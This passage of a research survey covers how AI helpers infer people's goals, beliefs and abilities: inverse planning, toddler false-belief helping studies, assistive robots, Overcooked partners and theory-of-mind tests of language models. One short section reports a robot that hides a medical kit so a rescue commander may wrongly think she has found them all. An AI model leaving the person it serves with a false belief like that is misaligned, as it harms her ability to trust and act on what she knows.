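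In one example, an agent is going to rebuild a tower of six lettered blocks to spell "year", "yeast" or "tray", each of which takes at least 14 actions. The observer sees the agent lift T off A, lift R off E and later pick T up again. A 14-action plan for "tray" can include all three actions, but any plan for "year" or "yeast" that includes them takes longer, so only "tray" remains a candidate.

This method can fail if the recipient makes a single unnecessary move. In another example, an agent wanders a little on its way across a grid to one of six goals. Its path fits none of the lowest-cost plans, so the method rules out all six goals, including the right one. In *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, Ramírez and Geffner therefore calculate probabilities instead. For each goal, they run the planner once to find the lowest-cost plan that includes the observed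 actions and once to find the lowest-cost plan that does not. The difference between the two costs replaces the extra cost in the formula. On the grid, goals A, B and C are the most likely up to the third step, and C and D are the most likely after the seventh. After the eleventh, only E, the agent's actual goal, is left.

The comparison with plans that avoid the observed actions can distinguish goals that the simple formula rates as equally likely. Suppose an agent that cannot move diagonally moves up one square, and it has three possible goals, one straight above its starting point and the others above it to the left and right. The move wastes no steps under any of the three goals, so the simple formula gives them the same probability. But an agent going straight up had no other good move, while an agent going up and to the left could just as well have started with a step to the left. If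 avoiding the upward move would add two steps for the goal straight above and none for the others, then at β = 1 the probability of that goal rises from one third to about 0.47.

Ramírez and Geffner tested the probabilistic version on six kinds of problem. In the block problems, the goal was one of twenty words, and the optimal plans had 10 to 12 actions. When the observer saw a tenth of the actions, or about one, an average of six words tied for most likely, and the true word was always among them. When the observer saw half the actions, about two words tied. These results come from an exact planner, which took about twenty minutes or more per problem on 2010 hardware. A fast, approximate planner took under a minute, but even with every action observed, the true word was among the most likely in only 73% of the problems. In four of the six kinds of problem, the observed actions came from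 optimal plans, so the agents were fully rational by the method's standard. *Goal Recognition over POMDPs* extends the approach to agents that see only part of their surroundings.

### Do people infer goals in this way?

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum compared inverse planning with human judgment in three experiments. Participants watched a figure move through a simple maze and either identified its goal while it moved, identified its goal afterwards, or predicted where it would go next. The model gave the figure a penalty of 1 for a straight step and √2 for a diagonal one. It also gave a penalty of 1 for standing still, since a figure with a goal should keep moving.

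The researchers mainly wanted to know what kinds of goals people attribute to someone they are watching. If a woman walking down the street suddenly turns and runs the other way, she may have changed her mind, or she may have posted a letter and be heading to her next errand. An observer who assumes that she has one fixed destination can only explain the turn as a mistake. The researchers therefore compared versions of the model in which goals stay fixed, can change on the way, or include a stop before the final destination. They conclude that people's inferences are approximately rational and that people switch between these kinds of goals as the situation requires. But the possible goals were objects in the maze, so participants did not have to come up with them.

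*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which the goal was out of sight. A student leaves his office to buy lunch from a food truck. He walks past the Korean truck and around a building, sees the Lebanese truck parked there, and goes back to the Korean one. Sixteen participants judged that he liked Mexican food best, although there was no Mexican truck in the scene. A rule such as "people want what they walk towards" would not give this answer. The paper's model does, because it includes what the student could see, what he expected to find, and the effort of walking. The researchers set β to the value that best matched the participants' answers, so the experiment can show how rational people assume others to be, but not how rational others are.

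In both experiments, people watched a figure that took no notice of them. A recipient who knows that a helper is watching can choose actions that are easier to interpret. In a study of this by Kumar and Steyvers, 80 pairs of players each played ten rounds of the block-moving game and could not talk. The recipient had one of 48 secret goals, such as moving all the blue blocks to room C, and the helper could move a block or pass. Some moves bring the recipient equally close to the goal but reveal different amounts about it. In one layout, moving a blue block straight to room C fits six of the goals, while lifting a green block off a blue one fits twelve. Recipients' useful first moves tended to fit fewer goals than useful moves chosen at random would have (p = 0.002).

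The helpers passed on more than 40% of their first turns and made more useful moves later. Kumar and Steyvers reproduced this with a model helper that tends to pass while its two most likely goals are close together. A model without this rule moved too early. But they added the rule to account for the waiting, and mention that the players may have been unsure which goals were possible. They also did not test a model helper that takes into account why the recipient chose one useful move over another. So their experiment suggests that recipients choose moves with the helper in mind, but leaves open whether helpers interpret the moves that way.

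### Instructions as evidence

Speaking is also an action, so a helper can consider how likely a person with a given goal would be to say these words. When a listener considers why the speaker chose the words, linguists call it pragmatic interpretation. Someone carrying a box who says "Can you hold that door?" means the door ahead, not the one they have just come through, although the sentence could refer to either.

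Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built a helper called CLIPS that infers a person's goal from both their words and their movements. For each candidate goal, it computes a joint plan for the person and the helper. It assumes the person will mention only a few important steps of this plan, because talking takes effort. A language model then estimates how likely the person's actual words are as a way of expressing those steps. CLIPS multiplies this by the likelihood of the person's movements, applies Bayes' rule to get the probability of each goal, and takes the action with the lowest expected cost over the goals that are still possible.

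The researchers tested CLIPS on a grid with locked doors, colored keys and four gems, one of which the person wanted. In one problem, the person asks for a red key when there are three, and CLIPS fetches the one that helps the person reach the gem they seem to want. In another, the person asks for one red key but needs two to reach the red gem, and CLIPS brings both. The researchers also used a simulated household, where a person puts three plates on the table and asks for "the forks and knives", and the helper has to work out that this means three of each.

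A joint plan predicts the helper's actions as well as the person's, so a helper that uses one to infer the person's goal could easily mistake its own behavior for evidence. If it had not moved yet, it would then conclude that the person's goal requires no help. CLIPS avoids this error by inferring the goal only from what the person does and says.

One hundred people also judged the 30 problems on the grid, giving 50 answers for each. The table compares them with CLIPS and several simpler methods. A random guess among the four gems would give the true goal a probability of 0.25, and no method could reach 1 because some problems do not contain enough information to identify the goal.

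| Method | Probability given to the true goal | Share of the chosen help that was right | Share of the right help that was chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Words only, with inverse planning | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Movements only, with inverse planning | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Literal reading of the words | not applicable | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.37 |

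The helper learned much more from words than from movements, and it did best with both. In the household, CLIPS assigned the true goal a probability of 0.63 on average, compared with 0.37 using only words and 0.25 using only movements. On the grid, GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can process images, did little better than guessing. However, it saw only the last frame of each animation and is several generations old, so its score is weak evidence of how well current language models infer goals.

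These results also bear on the question the block-moving game left open. People's choices of help correlated at 0.96 with those of CLIPS and at only about 0.5 with a literal reading of the instruction. People seem to use the speaker's plan to interpret an instruction, at least when they have time to consider someone else's problem.

The comparison favors CLIPS in some respects. Its designers wrote the problems with ambiguous and incomplete instructions in mind. To measure how much the helper sped things up, they paired it with a simulated person who planned jointly, as CLIPS assumes people do, but real people sometimes ask for the wrong thing or have no plan for the helper at all. CLIPS also cannot ask what someone means, and it checks every goal on its list, which becomes impractical when the list is long.

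### A missing goal and goals that look alike

Inverse planning assigns probabilities that add up to one across the listed goals, even if the true goal is not among them. Suppose the man in the corridor wants to switch on a light a few steps to his left. After he takes two steps, a helper that has considered only the kitchen and the workshop will wrongly be 98% sure that he is going to the kitchen. Ramírez and Geffner's original method could at least end up with an empty list when no goal fitted, which would warn the helper that a goal was missing.

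One remedy is to keep "something else" on the list, as a goal under which every action is about equally unlikely. It gains probability when all the named goals fit poorly, so the helper knows to hold back or ask. But this doesn't help with the light switch until the man stops walking, because until then his steps fit the goal of going to the kitchen perfectly. A longer list would help, but it takes more computing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a program could propose likely hypotheses and revise them as evidence comes in, instead of checking them all.

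Even when an observer has a complete list of possible goals, two of them can lead to the same behavior. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (Chandra, Li et al., 2023) gives the example of a robot whose goal is to help a walking cube of cheese. The cheese is already where it wants to be, so the robot goes off to its own destination. An observer can't tell this robot from one that doesn't care about the cheese until they see a situation in which the two would act differently, such as one where the cheese is stuck.

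The agent itself can also remove the doubt. Chandra and colleagues wrote a program that chooses animated characters' movements according to what an inverse planner would infer from them. In one of their studies, viewers were nine times as likely to recognize the relationship between two characters as when the characters simply pursued their goals efficiently. The recipients in the block-moving game seem to have done something similar unprompted. Sometimes the doubt doesn't matter. In one of the grid problems, the person asks CLIPS to unlock a red door when there are two, and CLIPS opens the one that leads to both gems the person might want.

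### What people want and how they err

A more basic problem would remain even if the helper knew exactly what someone would do in every possible situation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, imagine such a helper trying to divide the person's behavior into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. They prove that any reward function can fit the behavior, because there is always a planner that would turn it into exactly those actions.

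The man who walks to the kitchen may want to be there and plan well, may want to avoid it and plan so badly that he always does the opposite of what would serve him, or may want nothing and just walk. The first two explanations are indistinguishable in the inverse-planning formula, because reversing the sign of β and of all his rewards leaves every prediction the same. If he does want to be in the kitchen, a helper that believed the second explanation would predict his actions perfectly but try to keep him out.

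Choosing the simplest explanation may not reveal the person's goal. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. By this measure, the reversed explanation is about as simple as the true one, since it adds little more than two minus signs. An explanation in which the person plans perfectly and wants to do exactly what they do may be simpler still, because it requires hardly more than a description of the behavior. The true explanation, by contrast, has to include the person's biases in detail. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and seemingly more so for chocolate than for wine.

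The proof about the reversed explanation is short and hard to dispute. Armstrong and Mindermann also claim that the true explanation is more complex than the bad ones, but they call this a conjecture. They support it by noting that people from different cultures disagree about what is rational, and that one person may change their mind about it. If the conjecture is false, simplicity might rule out some of the bad explanations, but it still would not rule out the reversed one.

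Their answer is that the helper needs assumptions that it can't get from observation. People constantly judge what others want and what mistakes they make, and their judgments often agree, so they must share some assumptions of this kind. One is that people mostly act to further their goals rather than to thwart them, which means that β in the formula is positive. This assumption alone rules out the reversed explanation. Inverse planning works well in mazes because everybody takes the assumption for granted there.

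A helper that assumes people make only random errors can misread their goals when they repeat the same error. Suppose a man wants to stop smoking but buys cigarettes every day. The helper would treat each purchase as further evidence that he wants to smoke, and after a month it would be certain and buy cigarettes for him. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Owain Evans and colleagues, who ran into this problem and built models that infer a person's preferences together with particular biases, such as short-sighted planning. Such a model can allow for the possibility that the man gives too much weight to the next hour. But somebody has to decide which biases to include in the model, and whether a preference for the next hour is a bias at all.

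The helper could also listen to the man, who may say that he wants to quit. Words were better evidence than actions in the tests of CLIPS, and they will often be enough to identify his goal. But speaking is behavior too, so the helper has to assume that he means what he says and knows what he wants. Armstrong and Mindermann mention that people can describe their own values differently when the order of the questions changes.

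## Modelling what the other believes and is able to do

A helper that has correctly identified the recipient's goal may still not know how to help. Suppose the man in the corridor is going to the kitchen to make coffee, and someone has moved the coffee to the top shelf. If he can reach the shelf but doesn't know about the move, the helper only needs to tell him. If he knows but can't reach it, the helper should take the tin down. If he knows and can reach it, he needs no help. And if he has heard about the move and the helper puts the tin back in its old place without telling him, he may climb a stepladder to look for it on the top shelf.

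In a Markov decision process, the man's abilities appear in the transition probabilities. His beliefs are his estimate of the state of the world, which may be wrong, and his habits affect which action he chooses. A helper that is right about his goal can still mispredict his next action if it misjudges any of these.

### Helping someone who is mistaken

Psychologists had mostly tested small children's understanding of false beliefs by asking them questions or measuring where and how long they looked. *Eighteen-month-old infants show false belief understanding in an active helping paradigm* (Buttelmann, Carpenter and Tomasello, 2009) describes a test in which children have to act on this understanding. The child first learns to lock and unlock two boxes. A man shows the child a toy, puts it in one of the boxes and leaves the room. While he is away, a second experimenter invites the child to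 play a trick on the man, moves the toy to the other box and locks both. The man returns, tries to open the box where he left the toy, and sits down between the boxes looking puzzled.

In a comparison group, the man stays in the room and watches her move the toy, then pulls at the same box. Since he knows it is empty, he must want to open it for some other reason, and the child can help by opening it. When he has missed the move, he presumably wants his toy, so the child should go to the other box. The researchers recorded which box each child opened or touched first.

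| Age | Children | Went to the toy when the man had missed the move | Opened the box he was pulling at when he had seen the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 months | 24 | 83% | 75% |
| 18 months | 50 | 72% | 84% |
| 16 months | 50 | 80% | 56% |

The two older groups clearly treated the two situations differently. The 16-month-olds did too, but they did no better than chance when the man had seen the move, so some of them may just have wanted the caterpillar. The figures also leave out 18 children aged 18 months and 26 aged 16 months who did not help at all.

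Buttelmann and colleagues think the results can't be explained just by the children noticing that the man didn't know where the toy was. A child who saw him as merely ignorant, rather than as having a false belief, would have no reason to conclude that he wanted the toy, and the obvious way to help would be with the box he was pulling at. If children fetched the toy simply because it was attractive, they should have done so in the comparison group as well. The argument therefore depends heavily on what the comparison group did.

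### Beliefs or reasons

Priewasser, Rafetseder and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Helping as an early indicator of a theory of mind* with 28 children, most of them around two years old. The original study's first author had trained the researchers in the procedure. When the adult had missed the move, 79% of the children went first to the toy. The figure rises to 93% if it includes two children who opened the empty box only to show the adult that it was empty, and then fetched the toy. But when the adult had seen the move, only 43% opened the empty box, compared with 81% in the original groups of 18- and 30-month-olds. Most of these children seemed not to know what the adult wanted.

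Priewasser and colleagues also noticed that the two situations differ in more than the adult's belief. An adult who has to interrupt a game to fetch keys will probably want to continue it, and people don't usually play tricks on someone with a toy that doesn't belong to that person. An adult who watches someone else move the toy and doesn't object seems to have lost interest in it. Children could use these signs to work out who wants the toy without considering what anyone believes.

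The philosopher Johannes Roessler and the psychologist Josef Perner had already proposed, in *Pro-social cognition* (2015), that toddlers understand action in this way. In their example, Max takes an umbrella. One explanation is that he wants to stay dry and believes an umbrella will do that. Another is that getting wet is unpleasant and an umbrella prevents it. The second explanation mentions only facts that count in favor of the action, and Roessler and Perner think toddlers use explanations of this kind, which they call teleological. A toddler can still allow for differences between people, for example that rain is good for Max if he is a frog, but has no notion of something being good *in Max's opinion*.

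To test this idea, Priewasser and colleagues added a third box that had never held the toy. In the key condition, the adult didn't see the toy being moved and then tried to open this third box. According to the researchers, a child who tracks beliefs should see that the adult can't be looking for the toy there, and should help open the third box. A child who only thinks the adult wants the toy should fetch it. Of 24 children, 18 went to the toy. The data were about 1,300 times more likely if children had no preference between the toy's box and the third box than if they favored the third box as strongly as the researchers expected of children who track beliefs.

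The test was noisy, since 53% of all the children chose whichever box stood in the middle. A more serious objection is that a child who tracks beliefs need not open the third box, as the philosopher Jacob (2017) argues in *Can teleology explain why very young children help a mistaken agent?* The adult has never put anything in that box and has no evident reason to open it, so the child may be baffled, remember that the adult is keen on the toy and wrong about where it is, and fetch it. Jacob also questions whether the rival account avoids assuming that children track beliefs. On that account, children correct the adult's error, but he doesn't see how they could recognize an error without representing what the adult wrongly thinks.

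Jacob's reply preserves the belief account, but if children who track beliefs would fetch the toy whichever empty box the adult tries, then fetching it is no longer evidence that they track beliefs. His point about errors is weaker than it looks, because a child can tell that a box is the wrong place to find a toy just by knowing where the toy is. The comparison group was supposed to settle the matter, but Priewasser and colleagues could not reproduce that group's results.

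The utility formula separates knowing what someone is after from caring about it. On Roessler and Perner's account, the two are harder to separate for a toddler who understands actions through reasons, since whatever makes it good for someone to succeed is also a reason for the child to help. Roessler and Perner suggest that a theory of mind is the better tool for manipulating people, because it lets one predict them without being drawn into their concerns. A serious limitation of teleological helpers, however, is that they can serve only goals they themselves regard as good. Roessler and Perner cite evidence that young children find it hard to make sense of an action whose goal they don't consider desirable, and they warn that such a helper may find people with unfamiliar aims unintelligible and so not help them.

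### The state of the evidence on toddlers

The helping task has replicated better than several related tasks. Wenzel, Dörrenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Actions do not speak louder than words in an interactive false belief task*, judge it at least partially replicable but doubt that it measures an understanding of beliefs. They repeated a similar task, in which an adult asks for one of two objects after someone has swapped them without her knowledge. Across two laboratories, they found that adults took her false belief into account, but found no sign that 17-month-olds, two-year-olds or three-year-olds did.

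To address the objection that infants follow simple rules about where people search, the original team devised a new task in which nobody moves an object (Buttelmann, Over and colleagues, 2014). Infants learn that certain boxes contain blocks, then choose what to give an adult who reaches for such a box when it contains something else. The 18-month-olds took account of whether she knew what was inside. Woo (2022), in *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs*, found that toddlers preferred a character who meant to help but failed because of a false belief, which also suggests some grasp of what others think.

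Tests that record where children look have done worse. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, published in 2021, concludes that one influential method cannot assess false-belief understanding in two-year-olds. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) confirmed that two-year-olds are sensitive to someone's ignorance, but could not reproduce looking-time results for false beliefs. According to the German research funder DFG, 47 laboratories in 17 countries then took part in a much larger study. In *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, the 703 adults looked ahead differently depending on whether a character knew where something was. The 521 toddlers did not show the predicted difference, although toddlers in pilot tests had anticipated actions from goals.

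In *Do infants understand false beliefs?*, Poulin-Dubois, Rakoczy and colleagues answer "We don't know yet", which seems right. For helping, the more interesting finding may be how much the children could do whether or not they understood false beliefs. A helper that knows where a toy is and that an adult wants it can fetch the toy without knowing what the adult thinks. It needs to consider the adult's beliefs when they are the only clue to the goal, or when the best help is to correct them.

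### Finding the step a person cannot manage

A recipient's abilities are easier to observe than their beliefs, because people often try something and fail. *Smart Help* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) simulates a household where a robot has to estimate a person's goal and abilities together. The person, also a program, makes breakfast, tidies a room or makes coffee, and has six limits that the robot can't see: how high it can reach, how much it can lift, and how well it can open things, close them, switch them on and switch them off. If the person wants to put a potato in the microwave but can't open the door, the robot should open the door and leave the rest to the person.

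The researchers first trained a neural network to estimate the person's current goal and abilities from a short stretch of recent behavior, then trained a second network to choose the robot's actions from these estimates. The robot earned 20 points for completing one of the person's goals but lost 30 if the person could have managed it alone, a net loss of 10. If the robot gives a probability *p* to the person managing alone, it can expect 20 − 30*p* points from helping, ignoring the smaller penalties for wasted time and the penalty for an unfinished task. This is positive as long as *p* is below two thirds, so the robot should hold back only when it is fairly confident that the person can manage alone.

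Cao and colleagues tested the robot in ten kitchens it had not seen in training, with up to 30 steps for each task.

| Helper | Tasks completed | Share of needed help that it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 48% | 51% |
| Same training, no penalty for unneeded help | 49% | 50% |
| Penalty from the start of training | 18% | 20% |
| First training phase only, no penalty | 42% | 41% |
| The same without ability estimates | 37% | 38% |
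| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 38% |
| Search program told the true goal | 59% | 68% |

Estimating ability made a modest difference. The penalty worked only when it was added after the robot had learned to help. When it was there from the start, the robot probably learned to keep out of the way before it learned to be useful. A search program that relied on estimated goals completed 18% of the tasks, so mistakes about the goal seem to have reduced success much more than mistakes about ability.

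Another measure, "helping necessity", was meant to show how much of the robot's help the person needed. The penalty raised it from 0.455 to 0.498. But the published definition counts failed tasks as zero, so the score should never be higher than the share of tasks completed, and for the full model it is. The researchers must have calculated it differently, which makes the improvement hard to interpret. They also excluded all combinations in which the person could finish the task unaided. No real people took part in the test, although the researchers describe the penalty as representing the person's feelings.

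Later in 2024, Weihua Du and colleagues introduced a similar challenge called CHAIC. Its helpers see the world only from their own position and have to learn a partner's physical limits, such as using a wheelchair or being unable to reach high places, by following and watching the partner. The tasks are longer and some take place outdoors, but the partners are still simulated. A real person with a weak arm may also tire, improve with practice or refuse a robot's help.

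### Help that the recipient does not notice

A helper can also make a recipient's goal easier to reach without the recipient knowing. *Planning for Proactive Assistance in Environments with Partial Observability* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2021) describes a rescue commander who has to find a medical kit on a floor with several rooms. A robot that knows where the kit is puts it in a wagon and leaves the wagon in a room she can easily get to. If she hasn't seen what is in the wagon, she may still search every room as planned.

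Such help can do harm. Suppose the kit was in room B and she searches the rooms in alphabetical order. She would have found it in the second room without the robot's help, but now she finds it in the fifth. The robot has shortened the best plan available to her but lengthened the one she is actually following. A helper that calculates her expected utility using only the true state of the world will miss this.

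Kulkarni and colleagues therefore have the robot track the states the commander considers possible, updating them with everything she can see. The robot looks for a plan that will reduce the effort her remaining task takes, given what she will then believe. It also considers how long she has to wait. In one of their computed examples, she needs 15 actions alone. If the robot gives most weight to reducing her effort, she needs 3, but the whole plan takes 14 steps, including the robot's. If it gives most weight to reducing her wait, she needs 5 and the whole plan takes 8.

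The researchers then showed people illustrated versions of the story and asked them to imagine being the commander. Six of 31 participants thought the robot was assisting them when it did not show what was in the wagon, compared with 25 of 31 when it did. Participants also rated their task as easier when the robot showed them the contents, at 5.96 rather than 3.22 on a scale where 7 means very easy. They were rating an imagined task, and the experiment did not measure whether anyone who missed the help ended up worse off. The robot also knew the commander's goal and how she plans, and the researchers assumed in their model that she pays attention to what it shows her.

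In a second story, the commander wants to find *all* the medical kits. The robot announces that four rooms are empty, leaves one kit in the fifth and takes another away with it. Kulkarni and colleagues present this as hiding unnecessary complexity, and participants found the task easier. But the commander may now believe that she has found every kit when she hasn't. A robot that keeps track of what a person believes can use this to inform or mislead her, and we can't tell from a low estimated cost which it has done.

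### Partners with habits of their own

Two agents can have the same goal, the same information and similar abilities and still get in each other's way. In 2019, Micah Carroll and colleagues studied this with a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a score and try to make and serve as much onion soup as they can before time runs out. The most common way to train a program for such a game was self-play, in which it practices with copies of itself. Agents trained this way did very well with their copies but much worse with people.

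The agents had learned to rely on a partner that behaves as they do. In one kitchen with two pots, the agents used only one pot. If a person started filling the other, the agent stood at its own pot, waiting for the person to finish the soup there. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents relied on traffic moving in one direction. When a person came from the other direction, the agent kept bumping into the person until the person gave way.

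Self-play had produced excellent players of chess and Go, but those are games between opponents. A program that prepares for a perfect opponent can only gain when the real one makes mistakes. In a shared task, a partner's unexpected move can ruin a plan that depended on a different one. Carroll and colleagues therefore recorded people playing the cooking game Overcooked together, trained a model to imitate them, and had a new agent practice with this model. The new agent generally did better with real people than agents trained by self-play did, although the imitation was crude. It learned to use both pots and to give way to its partner in a ring-shaped kitchen.

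Collecting human games for every task is expensive, so later researchers looked for ways to avoid it. In 2021, D. J. Strouse and colleagues at DeepMind trained many self-play agents separately and kept earlier, less skilled versions of each. They then trained a final agent with all of them, so it had to cope with different conventions and levels of skill. It scored higher with people than an agent trained with an imitation of human players, and people preferred playing with it. In 2025, Kunal Jha and colleagues varied the kitchens instead of the partners. Their agent practiced with a single partner in an enormous number of automatically generated layouts, so no fixed routine could work for long. It cooperated well with people in kitchens it had never seen.

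These results weaken the claim that a helper needs a detailed model of human behavior. Being ready for many kinds of partner can largely substitute for one. But *Overcooked* has few actions and a goal everyone knows, so an agent can recover from a wrong guess about its partner within seconds. Someone helping a surgeon or a driver may not have time to recover.

### Answering questions about beliefs and acting on them

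Language models are trained on countless stories about mistaken people, and many models can answer standard false-belief questions. SimpleToM, a 2024 test by Yuling Gu and colleagues, examines whether models also use a person's beliefs to predict and judge that person's actions. In one of its 1,147 short stories, Mary picks up a can of crisps in a supermarket and walks to the checkout. The crisps are moldy, but she can't see that. The model must answer whether Mary knows about the mold, whether she will pay for the crisps or report the mold, and, once told that she paid, whether that was reasonable.

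Most models could tell that Mary didn't know. But GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, predicted the right action only 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it had guessed between two answers. It correctly judged whether the action was reasonable 15.3% of the time. A score that far below chance means the model usually judged Mary by information she didn't have. When the researchers reminded it of its own answer about what she knew and prompted it to reason from there, the two scores rose to 93.5% and 94.7%. The model could make the inference but didn't unless prompted. An assistant at work usually gets no such prompt, because a person who doesn't know about a problem won't ask about it.

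Matthew Riemer and colleagues argue in a position paper that most theory-of-mind benchmarks for language models are broken because they test only what the paper calls literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do. We can test a person with a few questions because we expect someone who answers correctly to act accordingly. Language models are often inconsistent, so a correct answer is weaker evidence of what they will do. Riemer and colleagues propose instead testing functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's actions to a partner over repeated encounters. In rock-paper-scissors against a player who always chooses rock, this requires playing paper as well as predicting rock. Many of the open models they tested predicted well but adapted poorly, even to very simple partners.

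Developmental psychologists similarly stopped relying on where infants look and asked them to help. This did not settle their dispute, because children could give the right help for more than one reason. The same is true of language models. A model that plays paper in rock-paper-scissors may have a theory of its opponent or may just repeat what won last time. The difference may not matter much to the person who needs help until the situation changes. The scores come from models that were current around 2024, and prompting alone nearly closed the gap in GPT-4o, so newer models trained to reason before they answer may do much better. To test whether they would help Mary, one would have to tell them about the moldy crisps, give them a task such as adding up her bill, and see whether they mention the mold.

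## Choosing a helpful action while the goal is uncertain

A helper usually has to act before it is sure what the recipient wants. If it waits for certainty, the recipient may finish alone, but if it acts on a guess, it may do something useless or get in the way. Inverse planning gives the helper a probability for each goal, but the helper still needs a rule for choosing an action from these probabilities.

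### Expected improvement

Shen, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Proactive Assistance Agent with Online Goal Recognition*, measure help by how much it lowers the recipient's cost:

improvement = cost alone − cost with help

The cost can be time, effort or just the number of steps. The improvement is zero if the help makes no difference and negative if the helper gets in the way. It also depends on the goal, since unlocking the kitchen saves nothing for a man on his way to the workshop. A helper that doesn't know the goal can work out the improvement under each possible goal and average them, giving more weight to likelier goals:

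expected improvement = sum over all goals of P(goal) × improvement under that goal

It then takes the action with the highest expected improvement.

This can lead to a different action from planning for the most likely goal. Suppose a woman is walking towards an office (probability 0.4), a laboratory (0.3) or a storeroom (0.3). Unlocking the office saves her 6 minutes if she is going there. The laboratory and the storeroom are behind a shared door, and unlocking it saves her 5 minutes if she is going to either. The expected improvement is 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 minutes for the office and 0.6 × 5 = 3 minutes for the shared door. The helper should therefore unlock the shared door, even though the office is her most likely goal.

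The cost to the person of acting alone is the same whatever the helper does, so the action with the highest expected improvement also has the lowest expected cost. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' CLIPS minimizes expected cost, which is why it unlocked the door leading to both gems the person might have wanted.

Averaging over the possible goals is ordinary planning under uncertainty. Someone who needs a spare part and doesn't know which shop stocks it can choose a shop the same way. But to work out how much an action would help with any one goal, a helper has to predict what the other agent will do twice, once without the help and once with it. The second prediction includes whether the recipient will notice the help and change plans.

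### When watching conflicts with helping

Shen and colleagues point out that staying close to a person may be the best way to find out their goal, while the most useful thing to do may be somewhere else. Waiting can also reveal the goal while delaying the help. Suppose a helper is in the middle of a hall with a locked door at each end. The recipient is equally likely to need either door, and their next step will show which. Going straight to the right door saves the recipient 6 steps, and each step of delay reduces this by one. If the helper waits for one step, it saves 5. If it sets off towards a random door, it saves 6 if it was right and 4 if it has to turn round, which also averages 5.

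So the helper loses nothing by moving early, provided it can turn around. If it couldn't turn around, moving early would save either 6 steps or none, an average of 3, and it would do better to wait. A helper that compares only the useful things it could start on now would set off whether or not it could turn around, because it doesn't count what it could learn by waiting.

### Keys and doors

In one of Shen and colleagues' examples, the recipient is on a grid with two possible destinations, red and green. A blue door leads to the red destination and a red door to the green one, and each door needs a key of its own color. Alone, the recipient would need 17 steps to reach the red destination, including a detour to pick up the blue key. As the recipient sets off towards this key and away from the other keys, the probability the helper assigns to the red destination rises from 0.5 to about 0.8.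 The helper fetches the blue key and unlocks the blue door. The recipient sees the open door, skips the detour and arrives after 11 steps instead of 17.

If unlocking the blue door saves 6 steps on the way to one destination and none on the way to the other, the expected saving at this point is 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 steps. Unlocking the red door would be the better choice only if it saved more than 24 steps on the way to the green destination.

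The program divides the work into subtasks, each of which changes one thing on the grid, such as who holds a key or whether a door is locked. After every step it does the following:

1. It updates the probability of each goal from the recipient's movements. When someone completes a subtask, the recipient may make a new plan, so the program starts a new round of inference from its current probabilities.
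2. It lists the subtasks that the helper could do now. A helper without a key can only pick one up.
3. For every subtask and every goal, it calculates the recipient's lowest cost as things stand and the lowest cost if the subtask were already done. Picking up a key is no use to the recipient in itself, so the program looks ahead to the first later subtask that is, such as unlocking a door, and credits the key with that saving.
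4. It averages the savings over the goals, chooses the subtask with the highest average and moves the helper one step towards it.

Step 3 has two weaknesses. First, the program treats the subtask as already done, so it ignores how long the helper will take. The helper may therefore head for a door that the recipient will reach first. Second, the program looks ahead in the same way when a subtask would make things worse, such as by removing a key the recipient needs, but as Shen and colleagues describe it, the program never subtracts this harm from the average.

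In tests on about 500 layouts with two to six possible goals, the program saved the recipient 18.5% of its steps on average. It was also compared with four simpler helpers.

| Helper | Average steps saved | Share of layouts in which it saved any |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the nearest key to the nearest door | 4.1 | 40% |
| Averages over the goals but treats them all as equally likely throughout | 10.1 | 45% |
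| Commits to the likeliest goal after six of the recipient's actions | 9.9 | 58% |
| Commits to a goal once its probability passes a threshold | 12.0 | 62% |
| Full program | 13.7 | 65% |

The helper that never tried to infer the goal still saved about three quarters as many steps as the full program. With so few goals, many doors are probably useful for more than one. Committing to a goal after six actions saved no more steps on average than making no inference, although it helped in more layouts. Even the full program saved nothing in about a third of the layouts, and the published results don't show how often it made things worse.

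Commitment can fail because the way to one goal may pass close to another. In a second example, the recipient has to walk past the green destination to reach the red one. A helper that commits to green as the recipient approaches it will be wrong for the rest of the task. However, the experiment's threshold for committing was very low, at 0.05 above an even split, so with six goals a probability of about 0.22 was enough. Neither committing helper could revise its guess afterwards. The experiment therefore shows that it is bad to commit early and permanently, but it provides less evidence about a helper that acts on its best guess and revises it after every step.

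In another test, the recipient sometimes moved at random. When half of its moves were random, the recipient needed 143.8 steps alone, 76.2 with the full program and 78.3 with the helper that treated all goals as equally likely. Inferring the goal adds little when the recipient's movements are weak evidence of its goal. Shen and colleagues state that their program did best at every level of randomness, but in their figures the threshold helper did slightly better when 40% of moves were random, at 64.1 steps against 65.4.

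All the recipients were programs that detected every opened door and immediately found the best new route. The helper could see the whole grid and walk through walls, so it never had to choose between a good view and a useful position. Its effort also carried no penalty, although the utility formula would subtract one.

### Why a short-sighted helper can do nearly as well as one that knows the goal

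In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) modeled this problem mathematically, with a helper who sees the situation and everything the recipient does, but not the goal. They proved that finding the best course of help is PSPACE-complete, so no known efficient method works in every case. But their proof uses unusual cases in which the recipient's actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to help.

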